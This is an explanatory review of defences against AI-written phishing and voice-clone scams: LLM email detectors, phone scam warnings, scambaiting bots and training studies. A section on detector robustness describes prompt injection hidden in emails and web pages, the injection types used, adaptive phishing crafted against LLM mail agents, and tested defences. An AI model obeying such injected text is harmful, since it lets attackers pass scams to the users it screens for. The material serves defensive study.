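# Defenses against AI-enabled phishing and scams: detection, scambaiting bots and user training

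## AI-written scams, the defences against them and how a defence is measured

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that look legitimate to get the recipient to click a link, pay money or give up information. The messages come by email, text or chat, and each uses a story, called the lure, such as a waiting parcel, a locked account or a change to the company's vacation policy. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient with personal or workplace details. In phone scams, the caller poses as a bank employee, a police officer or a relative.

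Scammers can write messages with little effort using large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can write and classify messages. They can also use voice cloning software to imitate a specific person's voice from a recording. Defenders use software that flags scam messages and calls, bots that pose as victims to waste a scammer's time or draw out information (scambaiting), and training that teaches people to resist scams.

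### One scam, from first contact to payment

*Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, divides a scam into contact, engagement and a request for payment. A family emergency call goes through all three within minutes. The FTC (Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency) describes a call to a grandparent from a panicked "grandson" who says he has wrecked the car, is in jail and needs money. Huffman's *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (2026) adds that the caller often asks the grandparent to keep the call secret. A fake lawyer or police officer may then take over, according to the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, and the payment must always be sent at once, by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card. A wire transfer may go to a mule account, a bank account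 that receives stolen money and passes it on.

Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice cloning scam that mimics loved ones* (2026) describes a mother named Del Mastro who heard what sounded exactly like her daughter pleading for help on a scam call. She lost $5,000 and never got it back.

A detector can block the call before the phone rings if other people have already reported the number. If the call gets through, on-device detection can analyze the conversation and show a warning, as Google's phone warnings do. The detection runs on the phone, without sending the conversation to a server. Warning the user in time is difficult because the call sounds like a real emergency for the first half minute, and the clearest evidence, a demand for gift card numbers or a wire transfer, comes just before the payment. Filtering email is easier because the filter can check the whole message before the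 recipient sees any of it.

At any point before paying, a trained user can stop the scam by hanging up and calling the grandson on the number already saved in their phone.

A scambaiting bot helps only if the scammer dials it instead of a person, so it can't protect this grandparent once he has her on the line. While he is talking to Daisy, a bot built by the British phone company O2, he is not talking to a person. If the bot gets him to name a mule account, a bank can block the account before the next victim pays into it. The people who benefit never hear of the bot, which makes the benefit hard to measure.

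### What language models and voice cloning changed

For years, bad grammar was the easiest sign of a scam to teach, and it was there largely because many scammers wrote in a language that was not their own. The FBI's public notice *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) describes how foreign criminals now use AI tools to translate messages for American targets with fewer spelling and grammar mistakes, and to write them faster so that they reach more people. Sivaneswaran, Hewage and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic literature review of large language models in phishing attack generation* and concluded that LLMs produce coherent, persuasive text that fits its context, support campaigns in several languages and lower the skill an attacker needs. Most of those studies used datasets that the researchers had assembled themselves,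 so they are better evidence of what the models can write than of what criminals send.

AI has also reduced the effort needed to personalise a scam. A person used to have to research each target and write a message around what they found, so spear phishing went mainly to people worth the effort. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that about ten public social media posts per person held enough material to tailor an email, and that people who read such emails found them less suspicious than real phishing samples. The study did not send the emails to the people they described, so it measured readers' opinions, and field experiments would be needed to measure how many recipients click. Still, a correct detail about the recipient's hobby or last trip is no longer much evidence that the sender knows them.

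Voice cloning does the same to a familiar voice. A scammer needs a cloning program and a short audio clip, which the FTC notes could come from content posted online.

Some official advice still relies on people spotting flaws in the imitation. The FBI recommended in 2024 that people check images for distorted hands and listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, and experts cited by Click2Houston in 2026 listed unusual pauses in a loved one's voice. This advice becomes less useful as the software improves and such flaws disappear. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, already describes synthetic content as "increasingly difficult to detect".

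The remaining signs come from what the scammer needs, whatever tool he uses. He has to make an unexpected request, press for speed or secrecy because a victim who stops to check will probably find him out, and take the money by an unusual route that is hard to reverse. He also cannot answer the grandson's own phone, so the victim cannot confirm his story by calling a known number. The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word, which works because a scammer who clones the grandson's voice still does not know what the grandson knows.

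Real emergencies are also unexpected and urgent, so the first two signs are only a reason to check whether a call is real. The signs also fit quick scams much better than slow ones. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans a reported $7.2 billion in 2025, scammers make contact on social media or a dating app, move the conversation to a messaging platform, show the victim fake profits and encourage larger and larger investments, according to the FBI. By the time victims make the large payments, they expect the request and believe they know the sender.

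### How many scams involve AI

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472. That is about 2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI total, and distress calls imitating a loved one's voice made up a little over $5 million. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI complaints and reported 39% of the losses.

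None of this measures how much fraud uses AI. The FBI applies the label "AI Related" when the information in a complaint refers to AI, which doesn't prove that the scammer used it. Del Mastro could describe what she heard on the phone but had no way of knowing what produced it. The definition would also cover a scammer who wrote every word himself and sold shares in a nonexistent AI trading system.

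Undercounting is probably the larger error. A well-written email does not show whether AI wrote it, and only 803 of the 191,561 complaints that the FBI filed under phishing and spoofing mentioned AI. The share was 6% in investment fraud, where victims can notice fake celebrity videos. The FBI argues that many victims do not realise AI was involved, citing the gap between the $632 million lost to investment scams reported as involving AI and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams. This is plausible, but the gap does not establish it, because scams that did not use AI would also produce a gap. The data also cannot show a trend, because the tables for older victims have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, when the centre did not yet record the label.

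Complaints also undercount scams of every kind. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress, cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. Consumers reported a little over $12 billion in fraud losses to the FTC's database for 2024, but the agency estimates that the true figure could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Adding the FBI's figures to the FTC's would count some losses twice, because the FBI's complaint centre feeds the same database. The GAO found no government-wide estimate of scams and no common definition on which to base one. A fall in complaints would therefore be weak evidence that a defence had worked.

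### Measuring a detector

Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are phishing. The base rate, the share of all messages that are scams, is 0.1%. A detector flags 97 of the 100 phishing messages, so its recall is 97%. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate messages, so its false positive rate is 1%.

The security team now has 1,096 alarms, and 97 of them are right. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are scams, is 97 divided by 1,096, or about 9%. In general:

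precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Nothing is wrong with the detector in this example. Legitimate messages outnumber phishing by 999 to 1, so a small error on the large group swamps a near-perfect result on the small one. The same detector looks very different as the base rate changes:

| Phishing among 100,000 messages | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
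|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (50%) | 48,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,700 | 900 | 92% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 970 | 990 | 49% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 97 | 999 | 9% |

A detector can score 99% precision on a test collection that is half phishing, even if ten of every eleven alerts it raised in the company's inbox would be false. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the proportion of phishing, so they are more useful measures, though they can also change when the kinds of messages differ. Overall accuracy is close to useless when phishing is rare, because software that never flags anything would be right about 99.9% of the company's messages.

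Even if the detector caught all 100 phishing messages, its precision would still be about 9%. For half of the alarms to be right, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%. The harm done by false alarms depends on what an alarm does. A banner above an email delays the reader by a second or two. A warning that interrupts a genuine call from the bank is more disruptive, and people who have seen many false warnings may start to ignore them.

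### Measuring training

A training study usually sends employees a harmless imitation of a phishing message and records the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link (some studies call it the failure rate). Suppose 20% of a company's staff click in January, everyone takes a course, and 12% click in June. Factors other than the course could explain the drop. The June message may have been less convincing, a fraud in the news may have made people more careful, or some of the January clickers may have left the company.

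A control group, which gets no training, deals with these explanations. The company assigns employees to training or no training at random and sends both groups the same lure on the same day. If 15% of the untrained employees click in June and 12% of the trained ones do, the course lowered the click rate by 3 percentage points, and most of the fall since January had other causes. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for security training are likely to be more careful already. The course can still look weaker than it is if trained employees warn their untrained colleagues, because the untrained group then improves as well.

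A fall in the click rate from 15% to 12% can be reported as a reduction of 3 percentage points or as a relative reduction of 20%, because 3 is a fifth of 15. A fall from 2% to 1.6% is also a relative reduction of 20%, but among 10,000 employees it means 40 fewer clicks instead of 300. The relative figure nearly always sounds more impressive, but without the starting rate a company cannot tell how many clicks it would avoid. An intruder may need only one click, and there would still be 1,200 in the first case and 160 in the second.

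### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers have tested detectors mostly in the laboratory, by running them on messages whose true label is known. This measures how well a detector sorts those messages, but not whether they resemble a real inbox or whether a person would heed the warning. Scores are also hard to compare between studies, because most of those that Sivaneswaran and colleagues reviewed made their own datasets.

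Much of the evidence on phone warnings and scambaiting bots comes from the companies and researchers who run them, as counts of warnings shown and logs of conversations with scammers. Readers can use these records to judge whether a system can operate against real scammers, and on what scale. The records seldom include a comparison group, so readers usually can't tell how many people would have lost money without the system.

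Field experiments test whether training changes what people do by comparing trained and untrained employees at work. They usually count clicks on a simulated message, but someone who clicks would not necessarily go on to make a payment.

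## Laboratory tests of language models that detect phishing

### How a language model judges an email

Software reduces the email to text, usually the sender's address, subject line, body and any links, then adds a question and a required answer format. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely it was that an email was suspicious, using a whole number from 0 to 100. Their program flagged every email that scored 50 or more. A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more phishing. Other systems ask the model to label the email as either phishing or safe.

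Suppose an employee receives an email about a changed vacation policy, with a link to a page that asks for her password. An older filter such as a blocklist, which lists known malicious addresses and links, stops the email only if someone has already reported the link. Litvak (2026) notes in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* that phishing links often stop working within hours. Some are also hosted on services such as Google Docs, which a company can hardly block outright.

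A trained classifier learns from emails that people have already labelled. *AURA* (Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun, 2026) describes a system that first estimates the probability that an email is unwanted from features of its links, such as their length, their randomness and the number of unusual characters. If the estimate is close to 0 or 1, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a small language model trained on labelled mail reads the text, and the system averages the two estimates. Emails without links go straight to the text model. This approach is fast and needs little computing power, but the classifier has learned from earlier phishing and may miss new lures that look different.

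An LLM can flag a vacation policy email that requires a password on an outside website, even if it has never seen a copy of that email. It has learned from ordinary text what employers ask of their staff and how, so it can still recognize the suspicious request when the lure changes completely. The approach is weaker when the email contains no unusual request, for example when it only invites the reader to look at meeting notes and the request for a password appears on the linked page.

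### Detection rates and false alarms

In the third quarter of 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested five models on 20 emails each: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B. Five emails were ordinary spam, five were phishing written by human experts, five were phishing written by an AI tool and five were legitimate. The models detected more of the phishing when asked how suspicious an email was than when asked what it intended. This makes sense, because the apparent intent of a phishing email, such as a fake invitation to a research project, can be harmless. When asked about suspicion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 emails correctly. The researchers concluded that asking about suspicion did not increase false positives, but they also reported extensive false positives from some models, including Mistral's. Five legitimate emails per model are too few to determine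 whether the question increases false positives.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were tested on the larger set of 381 emails. Claude flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and none of the 18 legitimate ones. It caught all 301 AI-written phishing emails and all nine written by human experts, but only 43 (81%) of the 53 everyday phishing emails, some of which dated from 2007. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged two legitimate ones. The AI-written emails made up 83% of the phishing and all came from the researchers' own tool, so Claude's overall rate mostly measures how well it recognised that tool's output.

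The researchers had sent 51 of those emails to participants in a trial that randomly assigned 101 people to one of four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. Claude flagged all 51, although more than half of their recipients had clicked.

The result of no false positives is much less informative, because it rests on 18 emails. If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it gets through n legitimate emails without an error is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from setting this chance to 5%:

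(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 18 emails, the upper bound is 3/18, or about 17% (the exact calculation gives 15%). If Claude wrongly flagged one legitimate email in seven on average, it would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the 18. The company in the previous section needed a rate below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be right. To show that Claude's rate was that low, the researchers would have had to test about 3,000 legitimate emails without an error.

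Both models are also several generations old by late 2026. Litvak tested 11 mostly newer ones on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, enough to measure false positives properly. An LLM wrote the emails, and the phishing contained real malicious links. Each model worked under ten different system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before it reads any mail. Averaged over the six general prompts, the best detectors blocked a great deal of legitimate mail:

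| Model | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7% | 51.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.5% | 11.1% |

The prompt mattered about as much as the model. When Litvak told the models to put security first, they missed 7% of the phishing on average and blocked 57% of the legitimate mail. When the prompt described an efficient assistant that should avoid delays, they missed 55% of the phishing. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 97% depending on the prompt. Asking a model whether an email is suspicious, as Heiding and colleagues advise, therefore probably causes more false alarms, but they tested only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show this.

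*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance in three LLMs, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and in Jev, a model that returns a decision instead of text. On 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing, recall was between 92% and 98% and precision between 65% and 71%. Jev scored best, yet its results imply that it flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails. At that rate, if one email in 1,000 were phishing, only about one alarm in 400 would be right. However, the models received only each email's sender, subject and a few measurements, such as an urgency score and a count of spelling errors. Without the body, they could not judge what the message asked for, so the test is a poor guide to how LLMs perform on whole emails.

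### Cost and delay

The three LLMs in Malik and colleagues' test took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds per email and cost $0.03 to $0.10 per 1,000 emails. Jev took 0.58 seconds and cost under $0.02. Processing whole emails or using larger models costs more. Heiding and colleagues estimate $3.36 per 1,000 emails for GPT-5 and $8.94 for Claude Opus, including the cost of the text the models generate while reasoning.

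They also worked out how common phishing must be before the losses avoided exceed the cost of screening. If only 0.6% of clicks earn the attacker money, the break-even point is between 0.69% and 2.56% of all email, depending on the model. If 7.9% do, it falls to between 0.05% and 0.19%. The calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, and at the rates Litvak measured, the time employees would spend recovering legitimate mail could easily cost more than the screening. A company can reduce screening costs by sending only uncertain emails to the expensive model, as Berjawi and colleagues' system does with its text model.

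### Rewording, hidden instructions and translation

An attacker can try to mislead the detector as well as the reader by hiding instructions for the LLM in a message, a technique called prompt injection. This can work because the model receives the company's instructions and the attacker's email together as text and may not distinguish between them. Blocklists are not vulnerable to prompt injection because they do not follow instructions.

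*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 against prompt injection, rewording and translation. On 2,000 plain emails, half of them phishing, the models' accuracy was 95%, 94% and 88% respectively, so the paper's summary figure of over 90% does not hold for Grok-3.

For the rewording test, the researchers took 189 phishing emails that the models had nearly always caught and had GPT-4o rewrite them in polished business English. They then made 1,134 test cases by adding six types of injected text to the reworded emails: a changed task, a false business context, a claim to authority, a claim of certainty, a claim that earlier warning signs were mistaken and a fake technical approval. For the translation test, they translated 170 legitimate and nine phishing emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

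| Model | Missed after rewording | Missed after rewording and injection | False positives in English | False positives in translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 1.6% | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Rewording caused more missed phishing than injection did. GPT-4o and Claude missed fewer of the reworded emails when those emails also contained injected text, probably because a business email with instructions for classifying it looks suspicious. When the researchers added only the changed task to 1,000 phishing emails in their original wording, Grok-3 missed 12.3%, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude 1.3%. The models might have missed some of these without the injection, but the paper gives only overall accuracy for the 2,000 plain emails, not the share of phishing missed.

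Translating the emails caused false alarms. In Bangla, Claude flagged 30.6% of the legitimate emails, and its precision fell from 66.7% to 14.8%. The emails were machine translated, so awkward wording may have contributed to the false alarms. Recall did not fall for any model, although nine phishing emails per language are too few to measure it well. The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10 to 40%, but the highest miss rate under attack in its results is 12.7%. Only the false positive rates on translated mail come near 40%.

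Hasan and colleagues left defences to future work. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) built and tested defences for detectors that examine websites, where an attacker has more places to hide text than in an email. The system puts the page's content between unpredictable markers and tells the model to treat everything inside as evidence, never as instructions. It also tells the model to disregard any claim that the page is a demonstration or a research project, because such claims were the most effective attack. The system then looks up the real web addresses of the brand the page appears to represent. Finally, it checks that the model's answer has the required form, since a garbled answer can disable an automatic filter as effectively as a wrong one.

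On 2,000 imitation login pages with injected text, these protections cut the attack success rate against GPT-5 from 39.9% to 0.3%. On 25 real phishing pages, each injected with text in nine ways, they cut it from 52.0% to 8.9%. Their effectiveness depended heavily on the model, and 48.0% of the attacks using real pages still succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick. The protections did not raise GPT-5's false positive rate on 250 legitimate websites (1.2%, against 1.6% without them), but they raised the rate for the small model Gemma 3 from 6.5% to 25.2%. Checking a site with GPT-5 took 14.65 seconds on average, which is tolerable before an email is delivered but too slow for someone who has already clicked. The markers and the check on the answer should also work for email, though Koide and colleagues did not test this.

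### Old mail and attackers who adapt

None of these studies tested a detector on a company's live mail. Phishing made up 95% of the emails in Heiding and colleagues' study and about half in Litvak's and in Malik and colleagues', far more than in an ordinary inbox. The legitimate emails were few, written by an LLM or, in Malik and colleagues' case, taken from a public dataset with no record of who labelled them or how.

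Berjawi and colleagues came closer to real conditions by testing their classifier on mail from spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to collect junk. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.986 on emails from the same collections as its training data. It fell to 0.950 and 0.944 on the two spam-trap collections, more than tripling the shortfall from a perfect score. Spam traps receive no ordinary correspondence, so they cannot supply the legitimate mail needed to test for false alarms.

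The drop was far larger when the attacker could adapt to the detector. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested LLM assistants that read email and choose what to do with it. It counted a phishing email as detected if the assistant reported, archived or ignored it, or tried to unsubscribe. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, detected every phishing email from public collections, most of which date from the 2000s. The study then used each model's responses to make new phishing emails harder for that model to detect. GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus missed many of these emails, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still performed well. Four of nine other models detected fewer than 10% of the emails produced by a general version of the method. The batches were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a perfect score on the old collections did not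 predict which models would fail.

In Litvak's study, a defence created such a weakness. Telling the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain worked very well on the main test, where GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate mail. But the domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails in that test. They match much less often in real correspondence, where colleagues share Google Docs and send Zoom invitations. The same model blocked 72% of a set of 100 legitimate emails whose domains did not match.

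An attacker can also make the domains match by registering one and using it for both the address and the link. On 73 such emails, GPT-4o-mini's recall fell to 30.1% and GPT-5.2's to 47.9%. When the models explained why they had let one through, 98% of the longer explanations cited the matching domains. The models had followed the instruction correctly, and nothing in the email could show them who owned the domain. Litvak suggests giving them facts from outside the email, such as the domain's age, reports of known threats and a list of the company's usual senders. An attacker cannot change these by rewriting the message, but Litvak did not test how much they would help.

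## What operators report about phone scam warnings and scambaiting bots

### Google's warnings during a call

Majik B., who works in IT in California, answered a call that appeared to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address and described a suspicious charge. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, his Pixel phone then displayed a scam warning. He hung up, opened his bank app and found no fraudulent charge.

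The warning came from Scam Detection, which Google launched in November 2024. During a call, Gemini Nano, a small AI model that runs on the phone, analyses the audio for patterns common in scams. Google (2024) gives the example of a caller who claims to be from a bank and asks for an urgent transfer because of an account breach. If the model detects a likely scam, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning with buttons to end the call or dismiss the alert. The phone does not keep the audio.

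Scam Detection is on by default for text messages but off for calls, so people who never change the setting get no warning during a call. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, phones store messages anyway, while call audio normally disappears, so users should decide whether software may analyse it. When turned on, the feature runs only on calls that might be scams and never on calls with saved contacts, which should reduce false alarms. It beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes to tell the other person that it is running.

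At first, only English-speaking testers in the US with a Pixel 6 or later could use the call warnings. Google has since extended them to Pixel phones in 12 more countries, according to its help page *Use Scam Detection*, and to Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the US. The message warnings work in more than 20 countries.

Leaving out contacts creates a gap, because a scammer can fake the caller ID to show the grandson's saved number. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a check for this that Google introduced in June 2026. When a contact calls, the contact's phone sends an encrypted confirmation to the recipient's phone. If none arrives, the recipient's phone queries the contact's real phone to check whether it is making a call, and shows a warning if it is not. The check does not analyse the voice, so a better clone will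 not defeat it. It is on by default, but both people must use Google's phone app, and it cannot help if the "grandson" says he is calling from a borrowed phone.

Google gives no recall or false positive rate for any of these warnings, and no one appears to have tested them independently on real calls. Its help page says only that Scam Detection is "not 100% accurate". Google also cites a survey of early users, without giving figures, and a 2025 comparison of four phones. Google paid for the comparison, which covered only features that are on by default and so excluded the call warnings. Android's total of 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month counts everything the software blocked or flagged, correctly or not.

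### Daisy

In November 2024, O2 introduced Daisy, a scambaiting voice bot presented as a chatty grandmother with a kitten and unlimited time. In this kind of bot, one model transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply in character and a third model speaks it. Daisy told callers about its knitting and family and gave them made-up bank details. Jim Browning, a YouTuber who exposes scammers, helped train it. O2 got scammers to call by putting Daisy's number on the lists they use to find victims (Wise, 2024, *A phone company developed an AI 'granny' to beat scammers*).

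ISPreview's *O2 UK Reveals First Insights from AI Granny* (2025) reports that Daisy had talked to more than 1,000 scam callers by January 2025 and kept some on the line for 40 minutes. O2 put the total time at "hundreds of hours", an average of at least 12 minutes per caller if there were close to 1,000 callers. In one call, four fraudsters took turns trying to persuade the bot. Some scammers began to recognise Daisy, which suggests that a single persona becomes less useful the longer it runs.

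Willison (2025), in *O2 unveils Daisy, the AI granny wasting scammers' time*, could not tell whether Daisy was a lasting project or a short-term marketing gimmick. O2 announced Daisy just before International Fraud Awareness Week and gave raising awareness as one of its two aims. The publicity may well have done more good than the calls, since millions of people can hear about Daisy while only about a thousand scammers spoke to it, but O2 did not measure either effect.

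It is unclear whether Daisy still takes calls. After a trial, O2 made its newer project, AI-powered protection against scam calls, free to all customers on 30 October 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *O2 UK deploys free AI-powered scam call protection for all customers*).

### Apate's diverted calls and decoy numbers

Apate, an Australian company that grew out of research at Macquarie University, runs thousands of bots with different ages, accents and personalities, which should make them harder for scammers to recognise. Some scammers reach a bot by dialling a decoy number, as they did with Daisy. Others call customers of the telecom company TPG, which diverts suspicious calls to a bot before the customer's phone rings.

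Diverting a call to a bot protects the customer, but so would blocking it, and diversion risks connecting a legitimate caller to a bot. *Apate.ai use case* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports that TPG restored legitimate calls in under 20 seconds, but does not say how many it restored. It also reports 98% detection accuracy without defining accuracy. If this means that 98% of the diverted calls were scams, about 5,600 of the first 280,000 were legitimate.

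Those 280,000 calls wasted more than 100 days of scammers' time, according to GSMA. That averages about 31 seconds per call. The longest call lasted 54 minutes, so many must have ended almost immediately. Some of that time may not have occupied a person, because scammers often dial large numbers of phones automatically and assign a person only when a promising target answers.

The totals had grown by October 2026. Lacsina, in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, reports that bots had wasted 17 years of scammers' time over 2.5 million conversations, and that nearly 590,000 calls had been diverted from TPG. The average is about 3.6 minutes per conversation, but this does not show that calls have become longer, because the new total includes text conversations, which a scammer can leave open for hours while working on other victims.

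Seventeen years is about 149,000 hours. The United States Institute of Peace estimates that 500,000 people work as scammers worldwide, so each has lost 18 minutes on average since Apate was founded in 2024. Scammers who target Australians lost more, because Apate's telecom and bank clients are mainly Australian, but the bots take up only a tiny fraction of scammers' working time worldwide.

GSMA also credits the TPG project with preventing more than $7.6 million in losses, or about $27 per diverted call. It attributes the figure to a method used by Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre but does not show the calculation. The estimate depends on how many of the calls would have led to a payment and how large those payments would have been. An average of $27 per call could mean, for example, one loss of $2,700 in every 100 calls. Apate's founder, Dali Kaafar, more fairly described the money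 as "potential customer losses" in Startup Daily's *AI-powered cyber-intelligence startup Apate.AI nabs $2.5 million Seed round* (2025).

Commonwealth Bank uses Apate's bots mainly to gather information, which it says helps it issue alerts and block scams in near real time. *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers*, which draws on reporting by the Australian Financial Review, describes six employees overseeing the bots, which held 2,249 simultaneous conversations one afternoon. In one case, a scammer posing as Elon Musk offered Tesla shares and demanded bitcoin. The bot kept asking for another way to pay, and after 258 messages over 48 hours the scammer supplied an Australian bank account, probably a mule account. The bots produced 81 alerts overnight for staff to review in the morning.

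杨 (2026), citing TechCrunch in *AI初创公司Apate用智能体伪装受害者接触电诈分子以收集情报*, reports that Apate's information helped the bank cut its reported scam losses by 76%. The article does not give the period or say what else the bank changed. Reported losses across Australia rose 7.8% in 2025, so a national decline probably does not explain the fall. Stricter payment checks at the bank could, as could scammers turning to customers of other banks.

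### Account details from email and chat

Researchers can check more when they have the messages themselves. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analyses five months of messages from a system that emailed known scammers. The operator collected the scammers' addresses from spam traps and other scambaiting projects. A ChatGPT-based model, posing as one of ten potential victims, then tried to find out where to send the money. Siadati works at Cybera, a company in this field, so the study is not fully independent of the industry.

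The system approached 2,638 addresses, and 466 of the resulting conversations (17.7% of approaches) produced financial details such as a mule account. The study's headline figure of about 32% covers only scammers who replied, and the paper's counts do not quite support it. The paper reports that 1,285 scammers (48.7%) replied, which would make the rate 36%. The published 31.74% requires 1,468 replies, the number left after subtracting the 1,170 addresses that the paper elsewhere lists as silent. The discrepancy comes entirely from the project's first phase. The 17.7% figure avoids this problem and is more useful for planning such a system because it includes the approaches that fail. About half of the silent addresses were already inactive, so faster contact might raise the rate.

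Half of the successful conversations produced the details within 3.3 days, and the median number of messages was eight. A person reviewed every message before it went out. For the first 120 days the operators sent the model's replies unedited, and for the last 34 days they could edit them. They left 69% unchanged, and the share of approaches that succeeded was almost the same without editing (17.8%) as with it (17.3%). Successful conversations took 8.9 days on average without editing and 3.8 days with it. Part of that gap may be artificial, because a disclosure that takes two months cannot happen within a 34-day phase.

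Scammers who build a relationship first take much longer to ask for money. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, built CHATTERBOX to study them. Its 37 personas had social media accounts, daily routines and AI-generated selfies, and waited for scammers to contact them. When a scammer proposed a payment method, the bot was meant to claim a problem, such as a forgotten password, so that the scammer would offer another method and reveal more accounts. It refused gift cards because bank and cryptocurrency transfers are easier to trace.

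In seven weeks in 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and CHATTERBOX talked to 568 of them. Conversations with at least ten turns lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest lasted 46 days. Many scammers tested whether they were talking to a real person, and in 20% of conversations they asked for a selfie.

Payment details were much rarer than in the email study. Cryptocurrency addresses appeared in 2.9% of conversations and accounts on the payment service CashApp in 3.7%, typically after 70 or more messages. Both figures were 7.7% in conversations that moved to WhatsApp. Seven weeks is also too short to follow a scam that takes months. The language model cost only about $2 a day at peak use, but people approved the first ten exchanges with each scammer and checked in at least every ten messages after that, so staff time was probably the larger expense.

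### What happens when scammers use bots too

Wasting a scammer's time helps only if he would otherwise have spent it on a victim. If a language model runs his side of the conversation, he can talk to a bot and a hundred real people at once, so the bot hardly keeps him from victims. Even now, some of the people whose time is wasted are trafficking victims forced to work in scam compounds.

There is some evidence that scammers use automation, but not that they automate whole conversations. In *The Imitation Game* (2025), researchers who contacted a criminal service on Telegram first received replies from a labelled bot, then more natural messages that could have come from a person or a language model. One scammer in the CHATTERBOX study accidentally sent his supposed victim a request to improve a sentence, evidently meant for a language model.

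Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, simulated what might happen when both sides use bots. The simulated scammer keeps estimating the chance he is talking to a real victim. For example, a reply that bots give twice as often as victims do lowers his estimate from 70% to 54%. He then decides whether to continue, test the other side or give up. Every turn spent talking to a bot is a loss for him, and the conversation may expose a mule account.

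When 30% of targets are bots, the scammer gains an average of 52.9 points from a conversation with a victim and loses 32.3 on one with a bot. If those averages stayed the same as the share of bots, b, increased, he would break even when:

52.9 × (1 − b) − 32.3 × b = 0, so b ≈ 0.62

In the full simulation, where both sides adapt, scamming becomes unprofitable when between 55% and 60% of targets are bots. The threshold depends on the point values the researchers chose, but making scams unprofitable by wasting scammers' time would clearly take a very large number of bots.

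Bots can collect account details at a much smaller scale, and scammers' automation may even make this easier. When Satyam and colleagues cut the scammer's running costs to an eighth, his earnings rose, but so did the share of bot conversations that exposed an account, from 22% to 32%. Conversations were now cheap enough that he no longer gave up on doubtful ones. He still had to give a real account number, because he couldn't receive a real victim's money with a false one.

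In all 16 simulated campaigns, the scammers ran out of mule accounts before the defenders ran out of email identities. This was largely because the simulation assumed that the scammers started with 50 accounts and the defenders with 1,000 identities, and that neither side could replace what it lost. Real scammers recruit new account holders, so the protection lasts only until they do. They may also learn to spot bots. When scammers detected every bot and the bots didn't improve, the share of bot conversations that exposed an account fell from 22.9% to 2.4%. Bots that imitated victims better recovered part of that loss.

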